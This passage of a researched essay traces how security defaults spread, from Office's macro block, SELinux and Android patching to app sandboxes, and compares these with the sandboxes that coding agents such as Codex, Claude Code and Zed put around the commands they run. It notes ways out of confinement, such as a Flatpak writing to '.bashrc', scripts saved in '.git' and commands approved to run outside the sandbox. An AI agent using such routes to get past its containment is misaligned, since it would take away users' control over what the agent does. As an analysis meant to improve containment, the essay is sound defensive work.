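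Microsoft resumed the rollout on July 27. It kept the block and said it had made the instructions for users and administrators clearer. In the comments below the announcement, someone whose business creates Excel reports complained of hearing from clients about the block every day.

Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains several ways to make an exception. Users can unblock one file, and they or their employers can trust a folder, a website or a software publisher. Some exceptions are broad. Trusting a publisher, for example, allows every macro signed with the same certificate. Employers can also override the default through a policy. Documents whose macros a user had already enabled kept working without a new approval. Companies on the slowest update schedule did not get the block until January 2023.

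Attackers reacted to Microsoft's block on Office macros before most users had it. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) found that the use of macros in email attacks fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The data end a month before the main rollout, so the block can't have caused most of the fall. HKCERT's *As Microsoft blocks Office macros, hackers find new attack vectors* attributes the fall to the announcement alone. Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns with the most common type of macro in October 2021 and about 21 in June 2022. These numbers are small enough that decisions by a few large criminal groups could change the total.

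Many attackers switched to other file types. Proofpoint counted nearly 175% more campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, such as disk images and compressed archives. Containers could get around the block because Windows put the mark on the container but not on the document inside.

Attackers did not return to macros. IBM saw 93% less spam carrying documents with these macros in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after March. Disk images also became rare, probably because email filters had begun to catch them. Attackers turned to web links, PDF files and an Office flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2017. Since early 2024 they have increasingly used ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to run malicious commands themselves. ClickFix attacks target thousands of devices a day, according to Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025). The block almost closed off macros as a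 route for attacks, but these figures do not measure how much it reduced successful attacks overall.

### When a default survives

The protections differed in how small an exception they allowed and in who could turn them off.

| Default | Smallest exception | Who could turn it off entirely |
|---|---|---|
| XP firewall | One port | Anyone with administrator rights |
| UAC in Vista | One approval | Anyone with administrator rights who found the setting |
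| SELinux on servers | One file label or policy rule | The server's administrator, with one command |
| SELinux on Android | None for the phone's owner | The owner, but only by defeating other protections |
| Office macro block | One file | The employer, through a policy |

False alarms did the most damage, but they did not always lead people to turn a protection off. Fedora's developers disabled the strict SELinux policy, but most Vista users kept UAC on and stopped reading its prompts. An agent's sandbox could fail in either way. Agents run so many commands that even a low error rate causes many interruptions. If a sandbox wrongly stops one command in 150 and asks the user each time, a session of 300 commands will produce about two prompts, the most that Windows users in Microsoft's test tolerated. At an error rate of one in twenty, the same session would produce about 15. Developers may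 be more patient than those Windows users, but they would have to be far more patient to accept that many prompts.

A narrow first policy keeps false alarms down. The targeted SELinux policy began with a dozen services and grew once it was in use. The XP firewall did not filter outgoing traffic, and the macro block mostly did not apply to a company's internal files. But a narrow policy also leaves a lot exposed. Codex's default sandbox has a similar tradeoff, since it lets commands read almost any file.

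People also need an exception that is easier to find than the off switch. SELinux allowed precise exceptions, but an administrator with a broken website had to understand labels to use them and could run `setenforce 0` without that knowledge. With the macro block, unblocking one file was the easy option. Users of a coding agent face a similar choice between letting one command run outside the sandbox and switching to full access mode.

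Finally, someone has to put up with the complaints. Microsoft had a working firewall for almost two years before the Blaster worm made it willing to risk breaking customers' programs. In 2022 it lifted its macro block for a few weeks after complaints, then restored it. This condition is harder to test than the others, because the main sign that a company will put up with complaints is that it keeps the default. Microsoft's July 2022 promise to restore the block is better evidence, since it came before the block returned.

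All four cases are famous, which could make them a misleading sample. Defaults that cause no trouble rarely become well known, so famous cases probably exaggerate how much resistance a default meets. Few people remember that SP2 also disabled the Messenger service, a little-used Windows feature that accepted messages over the network, and Ubuntu's compiler protections attracted little attention once they were in place. Famous cases may also exaggerate how often defaults survive, because a company can drop one during testing and leave hardly any public record.

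Comparing two versions of the same protection avoids some of this problem, because both versions are equally famous. Fedora's strict and targeted policies appeared within months of each other and served much the same users, but only the targeted one became the default in a finished release. Microsoft's test of UAC is stronger evidence because the two groups used the same version of Windows at the same time, but it directly supports only the point about false alarms. The firewall comparison is the weakest of the three because Blaster changed what users and software makers would accept at the same time as Microsoft changed the default.

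## Fragmented hardware, operating systems and vendors

Microsoft could block macros from the internet by changing only Office. Many other protections need a new processor, a recent operating system kernel, a device maker that turns the feature on and developers who rebuild their programs to use it. A device that lacks any of these gets no benefit, so coverage is calculated by multiplying the shares that meet each condition.

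Suppose a new protection for phone apps has four such conditions. Of all phones in use, 60% have a suitable processor, and 70% of those run a recent enough kernel. Makers have turned the feature on in half of the phones that meet both conditions, and developers have rebuilt 40% of the apps on those phones. If every phone has the same number of apps, the protection covers 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.084, or 8.4%, of the apps in use. Putting a suitable processor in every phone would raise that only to 14%, while rebuilding every app would raise it to 21%.

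Multiplying the shares works because each one counts only the phones that met the earlier conditions. Published figures usually describe all devices, and multiplying those gives the right answer only if the conditions are unrelated. In practice they are related, since an expensive new phone is likely to have the new chip, the new kernel and an attentive maker. If the four figures in the example described all phones and apps, and the groups they counted overlapped as much as possible, coverage would equal the smallest figure, 40%.

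### How an update reaches an Android phone

Google leads the development of Android but cannot install most fixes on other companies' phones. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025) reports that Google usually writes and tests a patch, then sends it privately to chip suppliers and phone makers about 30 days before publishing it. Each phone maker merges the patch into its own modified version of Android, tests the result and, in some regions, gets approval from the mobile networks. Google can skip this process only for certain components that it has separated from the rest of the system and updates through Google Play.

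*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) measured how well the chain worked, using data from 20,400 devices whose owners had installed a research app. Between July 2011 and July 2015, Google shipped 28 versions of Android that reached a meaningful number of these devices. The devices came from about 300 makers and ran 1,270 builds. On average, 87.7% of the devices whose status was clear had at least one of 11 critical flaws. This figure measures exposure, and far fewer devices may have been attacked.

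The researchers concluded that device makers were the main bottleneck. Android versions took 350 days to reach half of all devices, but once a new version appeared on any device of a given model, half the devices of that model had it within 30 days. If users had been the main obstacle, updates would also have spread slowly within each model. Even among Google's Nexus devices, which got updates directly from Google, on average only 39% were free of the critical flaws, compared with 10% of other devices.

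Some repairs also required app developers to act. One flaw let an attacker on the network inject code into apps that displayed web content, and fixing it required changes to both Android and the apps. Google released the Android change in December 2012. In June 2015, 25.7% of devices that connected to Google's app store were still vulnerable.

Google can make a protection mandatory for companies that want to use the Android name, as it did with SELinux. *Trust, But Verify* (Possemato, Aonzo and colleagues, 2021) tested how far phone makers complied. It compared 2,907 versions of phone system software from 42 makers, each with the version of Android it was based on. It found that 579 of them, about 20%, breached at least one mandatory requirement, including 11 under Google's own brand.

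A maker can keep a protection and still weaken it, as some did with SELinux. Google's policy includes "neverallow" rules, which list kinds of access that no maker's additions may grant. Of the software versions that had SELinux, 29% had modified policies that got around these rules. Some makers had turned the rules into comments, so the software that builds the policy ignored them. Google's automated tests cover only part of its requirements, but Possemato and colleagues also found violations that the tests could have caught. Their figures count software versions, so one that ran on a few thousand phones counts as much as one that ran on millions.

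Google has tried to give the makers less work. In 2017 its Project Treble redesign separated the makers' hardware code from the core of Android, so that makers could patch the core without reworking their drivers. Some makers kept modifying the core anyway. In 2025 Google moved most fixes from monthly to quarterly releases and kept the monthly ones for the most urgent flaws. Its July 2025 bulletin listed no fixes, and the September one listed 119. Android Authority notes that makers now receive many fixes months before publication, which gives the details more time to leak.

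Many Android devices still did not get security updates in 2026. Google's March 2026 bulletin no longer mentioned Android 13, according to heise online's *Android 13*. Sharma's (2026) *Android 17 is barely making a dent* reports that 43.6% of active devices ran that version or an older one in October. The other 56.4% could get Google's fixes for the core system if their makers passed them on. That share is only a rough upper limit on coverage, because makers can still patch older versions themselves. Jungco's (2026) *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* puts the number of devices without security updates at more than a billion.

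These figures do not measure change since 2015, because Thomas and his colleagues counted devices with known flaws, whereas the newer figures count devices on old versions. In *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates*, Deng, Acar and colleagues (2026) followed 904 kinds of device from six makers between 2014 and 2024 and found that update timing differed notably by maker, type of device and region.

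A protection that needs the latest version of Android can reach only a small share of devices at first. Android 16 was on 7.5% of devices in December 2025, about six months after its release, and on 25.4% by October 2026. Android 17, which came out in June 2026, was on 1%.

### Routers, cameras and storage devices

Makers of routers, cameras and network storage mostly use Linux too, but no company has Google's power to set conditions for them. For *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022) downloaded 18,020 firmware images, each containing a device's system software, from 38 suppliers. They could unpack 10,685, which contained about 3 million program files and 7,977 Linux kernels. They checked these for protections that had been available for more than three years and were standard on desktop systems, using 34,000 files from Debian as a baseline.

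| Protection | Embedded files | Debian files |
|---|---|---|
| Stack protector | 29.7% | 85.3% |
| Non-executable stack, a form of DEP | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Position-independent executable (PIE) | 11.6% | 94.0% |
| Read-only table of function addresses | 18.3% | 98.1% |
| Size checks in risky library functions | 22.5% | 55.6% |

Two makers of storage devices, QNAP and Synology, supplied more than half of the embedded files and used the stack protector widely. Without their files, the share of embedded files with the stack protector falls from 29.7% to 3.3%.

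Yu and colleagues could check 2,831 of the kernels for the kernel's own stack protector. Only 753 (27%) were new enough to offer it, and 159 of those (21%) had it on. Multiplying the two shares gives coverage of under 6%. Only 14 of 2,062 kernels were new enough for address randomization inside the kernel, and none used it. On average, suppliers had built their kernels more than five years after the version they used was released.

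Old build tools added to the delay. Many suppliers assemble their software with Buildroot, which did not fully support the stack protector until 2013, eight years after the compiler did. Suppliers in the sample also used versions of Buildroot that were on average five years old. With both delays, a protection could take 13 years to reach a new product.

Suppliers also copied finished program files from one product to the next, and the same file sometimes appeared in products from ten suppliers. A copied file keeps its original protections until someone rebuilds it. The researchers tracked 279,000 files across successive firmware versions. For each of the five protections, more than 99.5% of the files neither gained nor lost it. When the stack protector's coverage changed between a device's first and last firmware, it fell more often than it rose.

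Yu and colleagues did not ask suppliers for their reasons, so the explanations here are inferences. The effect on speed and size may have been one reason. Together, the five protections made a set of test programs 17.3% larger, and 10.9% slower on a small computer of the kind used in embedded devices. But the German router maker AVM still had the stack protector in 81.5% of its files, while 11 other suppliers had it in none. Devices more exposed to attack were not better protected, unlike browsers on Windows. Routers had the stack protector in 4.1% of their files, compared with 10.4% for devices that use networks less, such as radio players.

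The non-executable stack did spread. Across all processors, it went from almost no files before 2010 to nearly all of them in the most recent firmware, and the researchers credit mainly the newer kernels. Many routers use MIPS processors, on which Linux had to keep the stack executable to emulate some arithmetic instructions until a kernel patch removed that obstacle in 2016.

### Protections built into processors

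The gadget chains that defeated DEP depend on false return addresses. Intel's shadow stack keeps a second copy of each return address in memory that ordinary instructions cannot change. When a function finishes, the processor compares the two copies and stops the program if they differ, so an attacker can no longer start a chain just by overwriting the normal stack.

Intel published the design in 2016 and sold the first processors with it in 2020. Windows supported it from that year, but developers had to request it with another linker option, `/CETCOMPAT`. On Linux, Ubuntu's compiler had prepared programs for shadow stacks by default since 2019, but the standard kernel did not support them for ordinary programs until version 6.6, in October 2023. For the three years before that, a Linux user could have the right processor and the right programs and still get no protection.

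Arm's memory tagging acts at an earlier stage of an attack, when a program first misuses memory. The processor attaches a small number, called a tag, to each block of memory, and the program's reference to that block carries the same tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so if a write runs past the end of one block, the tags don't match and the processor reports an error. The system also changes a block's tag when the program has finished with it, which catches later use of an old reference. There are only 16 possible tags, so an attacker who guesses at random succeeds about once in 16 tries, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program.

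In 2023, Google offered memory tagging on its Pixel 8 Android phone as a setting for developers, and it later offered it to members of its protection program for high-risk users. GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android for Pixel phones, built its own implementation, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025). But most Android users needed a phone with the right chip and had to turn the protection on themselves.

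Apple took longer but made tagging a default. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a technical account from September 2025, explains that the company found Arm's original design too weak to use as a live defence and worked with Arm on a revision, released in 2022. Because checking tags slows the system, Apple had its memory allocators, the software that hands out blocks of memory, separate different kinds of data first and use tags only for smaller blocks that this separation cannot protect. Since Apple's engineers knew where the system would need tags, they could estimate the number of checks and design the chip to handle them.

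Apple's memory-tagging protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement, is turned on for the kernel and more than 70 system processes on every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple argues that Android's version is less effective because Google did not integrate it as deeply with the operating system. Apple is a competitor, but it can cite published research in which attackers recovered memory tags on Pixel phones by exploiting speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. Apple also tried to adapt known iPhone attacks to get past the new protection and could not, though it has published no comparable test by outside researchers.

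Apple controls the chip, the operating system and the developer tools, but tagging still does not cover every iPhone or every app. An iPhone from 2024 lacks the hardware and will never get tagging, although Apple had already given older models its safer allocators. Other companies also have to turn tagging on for their own apps in Xcode, Apple's development tool, so for those apps it is opt-in, as DEP was on Windows XP.

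### Isolation on Linux

Agent sandboxes need no special processor, but they depend on the operating system. Every current Mac has Seatbelt, but Windows had no ready-made equivalent for agents. Linux has several tools, and their availability varies by distribution.

The older Linux tools are security modules, which add checks to the kernel. Fedora and Red Hat use SELinux, which identifies files by label, while Ubuntu and Debian use AppArmor, which identifies them by location. A standard kernel does not enforce both at once, and a policy written for one does not work with the other. An administrator also has to install the policy. A distribution can do this work for its own packages, but an outside company that wants to confine its program across distributions has to maintain two policies and ask for administrator rights.

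Landlock avoids both problems. It works alongside either module, and a program can apply it without special rights. What it can restrict depends on the kernel version. Landlock arrived in Linux 5.13 in 2021 and at first restricted only access to files. Before version 6.2, a program that Landlock barred from writing to a file could still empty it. Version 6.7, released in January 2024, added limits on TCP connections, which carry most web traffic. Ubuntu 22.04 and Debian 12 originally shipped with kernels that lacked both improvements. Ubuntu 24.04 has both, but Landlock cannot restrict UDP on its original kernel. Programs use UDP to look up internet addresses and could also use it to send data out. A harness can fill some of these gaps with seccomp, for instance by blocking the system calls that open network connections.

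Bubblewrap normally builds its restricted view of the filesystem with an unprivileged user namespace, a feature that some Linux distributions have restricted. It lets an ordinary user start a program that has administrator powers inside an isolated environment but not outside it. Those powers let the program reach parts of the kernel that ordinary programs cannot, and attackers have used flaws there to take over whole machines. Debian kept the feature off by default until version 11, in 2021. Ubuntu 24.04 uses AppArmor to deny these powers to any program without a profile that permits them, so bubblewrap fails there unless it has such a profile.

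Ubuntu's restriction, which protects the kernel from hostile programs, can disable the agent's sandbox, which protects the user's files from the agent. An administrator can make a narrow exception by adding a profile for bubblewrap, although a badly written profile lets other programs get the same powers by starting bubblewrap. The administrator can instead change a single setting that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. As with SELinux on servers, the broad exception requires less knowledge than the narrow one.

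### Which delays ended

Fragmentation delayed adoption but did not prevent it when the protection came with newer equipment or software. The non-executable stack reached MIPS routers as suppliers moved to newer kernels. Landlock's early gaps disappear when a developer upgrades the operating system, and memory tagging for the iPhone's system processes spreads as people buy new phones. Such delays can still be long. Arm published memory tagging in 2019, and even Apple did not ship it until 2025.

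Adoption stopped, at least for the life of the product, when a protection required more work on a device already sold. Thomas and colleagues saw only one version of Android on the Symphony W68 phone, and it had all 11 critical flaws. The program files that router suppliers copy from product to product are a worse case, because a new router can contain the same unprotected file as the old one.

Memory tagging on Android falls between these cases. As people buy new phones, more of them will have chips that support it, but most will not benefit unless Google or the phone makers also turn it on. The same is true of shadow stacks in Windows programs whose developers have not requested them.

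Ubuntu's limit on namespaces is unusual because upgrading makes the problem worse. A developer who moves from Ubuntu 22.04 to 24.04 gets a better version of Landlock, but a harness that relies on bubblewrap may stop working until someone adds a profile. If the harness then runs commands unconfined, the agent is less contained than it was on the old system, even though the new one is generally safer.

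## Sandboxes for ordinary applications: browsers, phones and desktops

Application sandboxes are the closest precedent for containing agents because they can interfere with a program that works correctly, by stopping it from opening files or controlling other programs as it used to. Address randomization and memory tagging rarely interfere with such programs.

Browser makers built sandboxes into their own products, Apple and Google required them for apps on their platforms, and the makers of desktop systems offered them to developers as an option. Nearly all applications ended up sandboxed where a platform required it, but adoption mostly stayed low where developers could choose.

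### Chrome and Firefox

In 2008 most browsers ran as a single process with all the user's rights. An attacker who found a flaw in the rendering engine, the code that displays web pages, could therefore read the user's files. Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) found that about 70% of the most serious vulnerabilities, those that let an attacker run any code, were in the rendering engine. Google released Chrome that September with its rendering engine in a sandbox.

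*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* describes how Chrome divides the work. A "browser kernel" runs with the user's rights and interacts with the operating system. The rendering engine runs in separate processes with very few rights and must message the browser kernel to get anything from outside them. A privileged process that handles such requests is called a broker.

When a user uploads a photo to a website, the browser kernel displays the file picker and gives the rendering engine access only to the photo the user chooses. An attacker who has taken over the engine can request a tax return in the same folder, but the kernel will deny the request because the user didn't choose that file.

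Google built the Windows version of this sandbox from existing Windows features (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009, *Browser Security*). For example, a restricted security token removes most of the process's rights, and a separate, invisible desktop keeps the process away from other programs' windows.

Chrome's sandbox required no configuration by users and took almost no capabilities away from websites. Browsers had never let a web page open the user's files at will, so the sandbox mainly enforced an existing limit. Google's team also visited the 500 most popular websites and fixed the incompatibilities it found. Plug-ins such as Flash were harder to confine because they had always run with the user's rights. For example, a sandboxed plug-in could not update itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* about Chromium. Chrome at first left plug-ins outside the sandbox.

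Firefox had a bigger problem of the same kind. Its add-ons could alter almost any part of the browser and read web pages directly, because everything ran in one process. Mozilla started splitting Firefox into several processes in 2009, shelved the work for a time, and began releasing the multi-process version to ordinary users in August 2016, at first only to people without add-ons. A compatibility layer then kept many old add-ons working, though slowly, while Mozilla tightened the sandbox over several releases.

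In November 2017 Firefox dropped its old add-on system, partly to make the browser faster and easier to maintain. After that it accepted only add-ons written for a narrower interface similar to Chrome's. Developers rewrote some of the old add-ons, but others disappeared because the new interface lacked something they needed or because nobody was maintaining them. Chrome avoided this problem because Google added extensions only after the sandbox was in place.

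### Phones

Apple and Google could sandbox every phone app because they set the rules before outside developers had written any apps. iMore's *The Mac App Store and the trouble with sandboxing* dates the practice to "the dawn of iOS apps". Privacy Guides' *Sandboxing Applications on Desktop Linux* (2022) points out that Android also sandboxes every app the user installs, while desktop Linux usually does not. Developers designed their apps within these limits, and users had no older, unrestricted versions to miss. For years Apple's store was also the only ordinary source of iPhone apps, so developers who disliked the rules had no other practical way to reach iPhone users.

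The cost of the phone sandboxes is hard to measure, because much of it consists of programs that nobody wrote.

### The Mac App Store

The Mac already had decades of software when Apple imposed a similar rule there. Apple had used a sandbox for its own system processes since 2007, and in 2011 it released a version for outside developers. An app in this sandbox gets a private folder, and its developer has to list an "entitlement" in the app for access to anything more, such as the microphone or the network.

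Apple planned to require the sandbox for apps in its Mac store from November 2011. It moved the deadline to March 2012 and then to June 1, according to MacRumors' *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps* (2012). Apps already in the store could stay without a sandbox but could receive only bug fixes.

*State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019) examined how well the rule worked, using 8,366 free apps from Apple's store and 4,672 from MacUpdate, an independent download site. The researchers launched each app and used macOS to check whether it was running in a sandbox. *R+R* (Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova) repeated the test about five years later and added open-source apps.

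| Source of apps | Sandboxed, 2018 | Sandboxed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| MacUpdate | 10.9% | 26.1% |
| Open-source collections | Not tested | 17.8% |

Almost all the unsandboxed apps in the store in 2018 predated the rule. The rise on MacUpdate is less certain than it looks because the later figure is based on only 564 apps.

Of the 173 apps in the 2018 survey that were available from both stores, 94 were sandboxed only in Apple's version. Differences in the kinds of program each store attracts may explain part of the overall gap, but they can't explain differences between two copies of the same app. Some of the unsandboxed copies may have been out of date or had extra features, but the comparison is still good evidence that the rule produced most of the coverage. A default in Apple's developer tools had a much weaker effect. By 2019 Xcode turned the sandbox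 on for new apps, but developers could turn it off, and many programs on MacUpdate were probably older than the default.

Some well-known programs left the store because of the rule. SourceTree is the closest to a coding agent, since it manages code repositories with Git. Its maker, Atlassian, explained in February 2012 why it would stop updating the store version. SourceTree used the SSH keys and Git settings in the user's home directory, but the sandbox gave the app a substitute home directory without them. Apple's migration feature could move the keys into the app's private folder but not copy them, so the user's other tools would have lost access to them.

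SourceTree also kept track of repositories anywhere on the disk, but under the sandbox it lost the user's permission to open them every time it restarted. Apple documented a fix just after Atlassian published its explanation. SourceTree would also have needed a temporary exception to open a Terminal window at the right folder, and Apple said it would eventually withdraw such exceptions. Atlassian thought that sandboxing was a good idea in principle but that Apple's version mainly suited programs that edit documents.

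TextExpander, which replaces typed abbreviations with longer text in any app, left the Mac App Store in June 2012. *TextExpander 4 Leaves Mac App Store* (2012) explains that the app has to observe keystrokes everywhere on the Mac. Other developers cut features to stay in the store. The maker of TextSoap, a tool for cleaning up text, removed some features and planned to restore them through a separate helper program, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Gaining Renewed Scrutiny as Deadline Approaches* (2012).

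Panic, the maker of the web development program Coda, tried for more than a year to make it work within Apple's sandbox. Apple suggested workarounds and temporary exemptions, but Panic decided to leave the Mac App Store, calling Coda "something of a sandboxing worst-case scenario" (Panic, 2014). According to Cabel's *The 2014 Panic Report*, staying would have meant removing Coda's terminal, its access to local databases and its ability to edit files as the system administrator.

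Some developers also objected that the Mac App Store did not support paid upgrades. Engadget (2015) reports that Quicken left for this reason, and that the code editor BBEdit left over both this and sandboxing. Arment (2012), in *The Mac App Store’s future of irrelevance*, thought many developers had put up with the lack of paid upgrades until sandboxing became "the last straw".

Panic lost little by leaving the Mac App Store. Coda sold a couple of hundred fewer copies in November 2014, the month after the move, than in September, the month before it, but its revenue rose by about 44%. Panic had raised the price from $79 to $99 and no longer paid Apple's 30% commission, so it received $99 per sale instead of about $55. Coda also had loyal customers who were willing to follow it. Cabel acknowledges that an unknown company with a new program would have found the decision much harder.

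BBEdit returned to the Mac App Store in April 2019, after almost five years away. Apple had made the sandbox compulsory nearly seven years earlier and had since improved it. The new version of BBEdit ran in the sandbox and needed the user's explicit permission to open files and folders, according to 9to5Mac's *BBEdit makes promised return to the new Mac App Store* (2019).

### Windows, Flatpak and Snap

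Microsoft was less strict with existing programs. In 2012 it introduced a sandbox called AppContainer in Windows 8 for the new style of app sold in the Windows Store. Developers of traditional desktop programs didn't have to use the store or the sandbox. From 2016 Microsoft let them sell those programs in the store too, and the programs could still run with the user's full rights. AppContainer therefore confined the new apps and any parts of other programs, such as browser processes, that developers chose to run in it.

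Flatpak and Snap are Linux formats for distributing a program with its own sandbox. Flatpak builds the sandbox with bubblewrap. Snap relies mainly on AppArmor, so most of its protection is missing on systems such as Fedora that use SELinux instead. In both formats, a package maintainer, who often has no connection with the program's developer, writes the list of permissions.

Dunlap, Enck and Reaves (2022), in *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux*, compared 283 desktop applications available in both formats in September 2020. For about 75% of them, the two permission lists differed in at least one broad category, such as access to files or to the network. The lists would usually match if maintainers knew exactly what each program needed. Some mismatches came from differences between the formats, so the researchers tested most of the applications whose file or network permissions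 differed.

They found some packages with too much access and others with too little. The Snap version of Mr. Rescue, a firefighting game, could open files in the user's home directory but worked just as well without that access. The Flatpak version of NordPass, a password manager, had no access to the user's files, so its import feature could not find the user's file of passwords.

Flatpak and Snap have a better way to handle cases like NordPass, called a "portal", which shows a file picker outside the sandbox and gives the program only the file the user chooses, much as Chrome's broker does. But someone has to change the program to use the portal, and a maintainer who only packages it usually can't make that change.

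### Programs that restrict themselves

A developer can also write the sandbox into the program. On Linux, the program can use seccomp to give up system calls it does not need. On FreeBSD, a program using Capsicum opens the files it needs and then gives up the ability to open others by name. On OpenBSD, a program calls `pledge` to declare which groups of system calls it will use, and the system normally kills it if it tries anything else. A companion call, `unveil`, limits the program to certain folders.

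In *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) searched the source code of the packages for four operating systems in 2023. They also counted how many of the processes running after a fresh start were sandboxed.

| System | Packages that call a sandbox directly | Sandboxed processes after startup |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | 0.68% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 0.62% | 16 of 137 |
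| FreeBSD | 0.14% | 3 of 47 |
| OpenBSD | 1.48% | 33 of 36 |

The package figures are rough. Of the 406 Debian packages that used seccomp, 97 were versions of Firefox. Many more packages depend on a sandboxed one, but sometimes only for a minor function.

OpenBSD scores high for startup processes because one project develops the kernel, the standard library and the core programs, and releases them together. Its developers could design `pledge` around what those programs needed, rearrange a program so that it did its sensitive work first and then gave up the rights to do it, and fix whatever broke before release. They did not control the thousands of third-party packages that also run on OpenBSD, and only 1.48% of those used the sandbox.

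The simplicity of `pledge` probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The developer of gmid, a small server program, wrote sandboxes for several systems. The Linux version, which used seccomp, took 549 lines of code, and the OpenBSD version took 96. The FreeBSD version, which used Capsicum, took 28, yet FreeBSD had the lowest share of sandboxed packages.

Alhindi and Hallett suggest that the harder part is knowing everything a program does, and sometimes restructuring it. Gmid also runs scripts for its users. Under seccomp and Capsicum, these scripts would inherit gmid's restrictions and could break, so the developer had to split gmid into two processes. On OpenBSD, the scripts do not inherit the restrictions, so the developer could sandbox both processes.

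The programs that a coding agent starts must inherit its restrictions, because most of the damage would come from them. A harness that restricted only itself would leave `git` and `npm` unrestricted. Landlock's restrictions are inherited, but in 2023 Alhindi and Hallett found no package that used Landlock to build a sandbox. They found it used only in kernel test code and a sample program.

### Sandboxed in name only

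A sandbox can be running and still confine very little. In Dunlap and colleagues' sample, 41.7% of the Flatpaks had permissions broad enough to let them escape the sandbox. They had access to the user's home directory or to most of the computer's files, usually with permission to write. Such a program could add a command to `.bashrc`, a startup file for the command line. The next time the user opened a terminal, the command would run outside the sandbox with all the user's rights.

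Snap's ordinary permission for the home directory excludes hidden files, which closes that route. Snap's other weakness is a "classic" mode with no confinement, which 9.9% of the sampled applications used with the store's approval. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, uses this mode.

Dunlap and colleagues therefore count 90.1% of Snaps and 58.3% of Flatpaks as having sandboxes that prevent escape. But a confined program may still have access to nearly everything its user cares about. About 78% of the confined Snaps had the home directory permission, which let them read or delete ordinary documents there.

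These permissions were getting narrower. Over the ten months to July 2021, about 30% of the applications changed their policies, and roughly 90% of the permissions they added were specific. For example, the maintainer of the Flatpak for Signal, a messaging app, replaced access to the whole home directory with access to particular folders.

Mac apps can have the same problem. The Eclectic Light Company's *the app sandbox* (2023) notes that some have so many entitlements that they seem able to do almost anything. These may be exceptions, since Blochberger and colleagues found nothing suspicious when they inspected the apps with the most privileges.

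They did find that some apps include helper programs with more rights than the app itself. Outside Apple's store, 95 of the 110 apps with helpers had at least one like this. Nearly all of those helpers had no sandbox, so an attacker who controlled the app could try to act through its helper. In Apple's store, only 4 of 64 apps had a more privileged helper.

Blochberger and colleagues also found six apps in Apple's store that requested the sandbox but ran without it. An invisible marker at the start of each app's list of entitlements caused macOS to skip the sandbox and launch the app anyway. Apple fixed the bug in 2018. An iPhone would have shut down an app that had no sandbox. When a Linux package is missing, Claude Code's default behavior is closer to that of macOS.

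### How far the comparison with agents holds

Agent harnesses are structured much like Chrome. The harness keeps the user's rights, as the browser kernel does, and runs commands in restricted processes. But Google wrote both halves of Chrome, so it could change the rendering engine to request whatever it needed from the kernel. An agent's commands mostly run programs written by other people, who assumed their programs could open any file the user can. In this respect the commands resemble Firefox's old add-ons more than web pages.

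Apple required apps in the Mac App Store to run in a sandbox. The rule covered SourceTree and Coda, which needed many of the things that a coding agent needs, including SSH keys, a terminal and repositories in any folder. Their makers could avoid the rule by selling outside the store. A store rule would have little effect on coding agents, because developers can download most of them directly from their makers. Users can also avoid an agent's sandbox more easily than those companies could avoid Apple's, because switching to full access mode usually takes one setting.

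Where sandboxes are optional, harness makers have an advantage over Flatpak maintainers because they can test their policy on the tools that developers use most, as OpenBSD's developers did with their core programs. But they can't work out an agent's needs in advance.

Entitlements, `pledge` and Flatpak permissions all depend on someone knowing roughly what a program will do before it runs. TextExpander was an early example of a program where nobody could know, because its users could write scripts that controlled other apps. *The App Store, sandboxing, and AppleScript* (2011) observed that it therefore needed access to all of them. A coding agent may need only the project folder to fix a rounding error, then need Docker and a cloud password for the next request. AppContainer also depends on knowing a program's needs beforehand, which is why it did not suit Codex.

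File pickers avoid this problem by granting access when the user chooses a file. Opening a project folder in a coding agent works the same way. After that, however, the model chooses which other files and network addresses to request, so a request doesn't show that the user wants to grant access. If the policy doesn't already cover the request, the harness has to refuse it or show an approval prompt.

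## What containment AI coding agents ship with

Of seven well-known coding agents, three (Codex, Cursor and Zed) run commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI each have a sandbox that the user must turn on, and OpenCode has none. Protection also depends on the sandbox itself, which may leave the network open, not cover some of the agent's tools or make it easy for a command to run outside it.

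### One command in a sandbox

Suppose a developer asks Codex to add a calendar to a web page, and the model requests `npm install` to download a library. Codex already has a policy for the session. At launch, it checks whether the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands in the folder but requiring approval for anything beyond it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Otherwise, it recommends read-only access.

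Codex then starts npm with reduced rights, using Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. The programs npm starts, including setup scripts in the downloaded packages, inherit these limits.

When npm tries to contact the server that holds the library, the operating system blocks the connection and the command fails. The model receives the error, and Codex prompts the user to approve rerunning the command outside the sandbox. If the user agrees, the download works, but the packages' setup scripts also run with all the user's permissions. Strangers wrote those scripts, and the user has probably never read them.

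Other harnesses allow narrower exceptions. Claude Code's sandbox sends connections through a local proxy that checks each address against a list. If the user approves the npm server, the command can reach it without leaving the sandbox. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, lets the user give one command access to a particular folder or to the network for a single run, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

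Zed, a code editor with its own agent, shows which extra permissions the agent requests and why. The agent can never request permission to write to `.git`, the folder where Git keeps a project's history and settings. Zed's stated reason is that scripts saved there could later run outside the sandbox.

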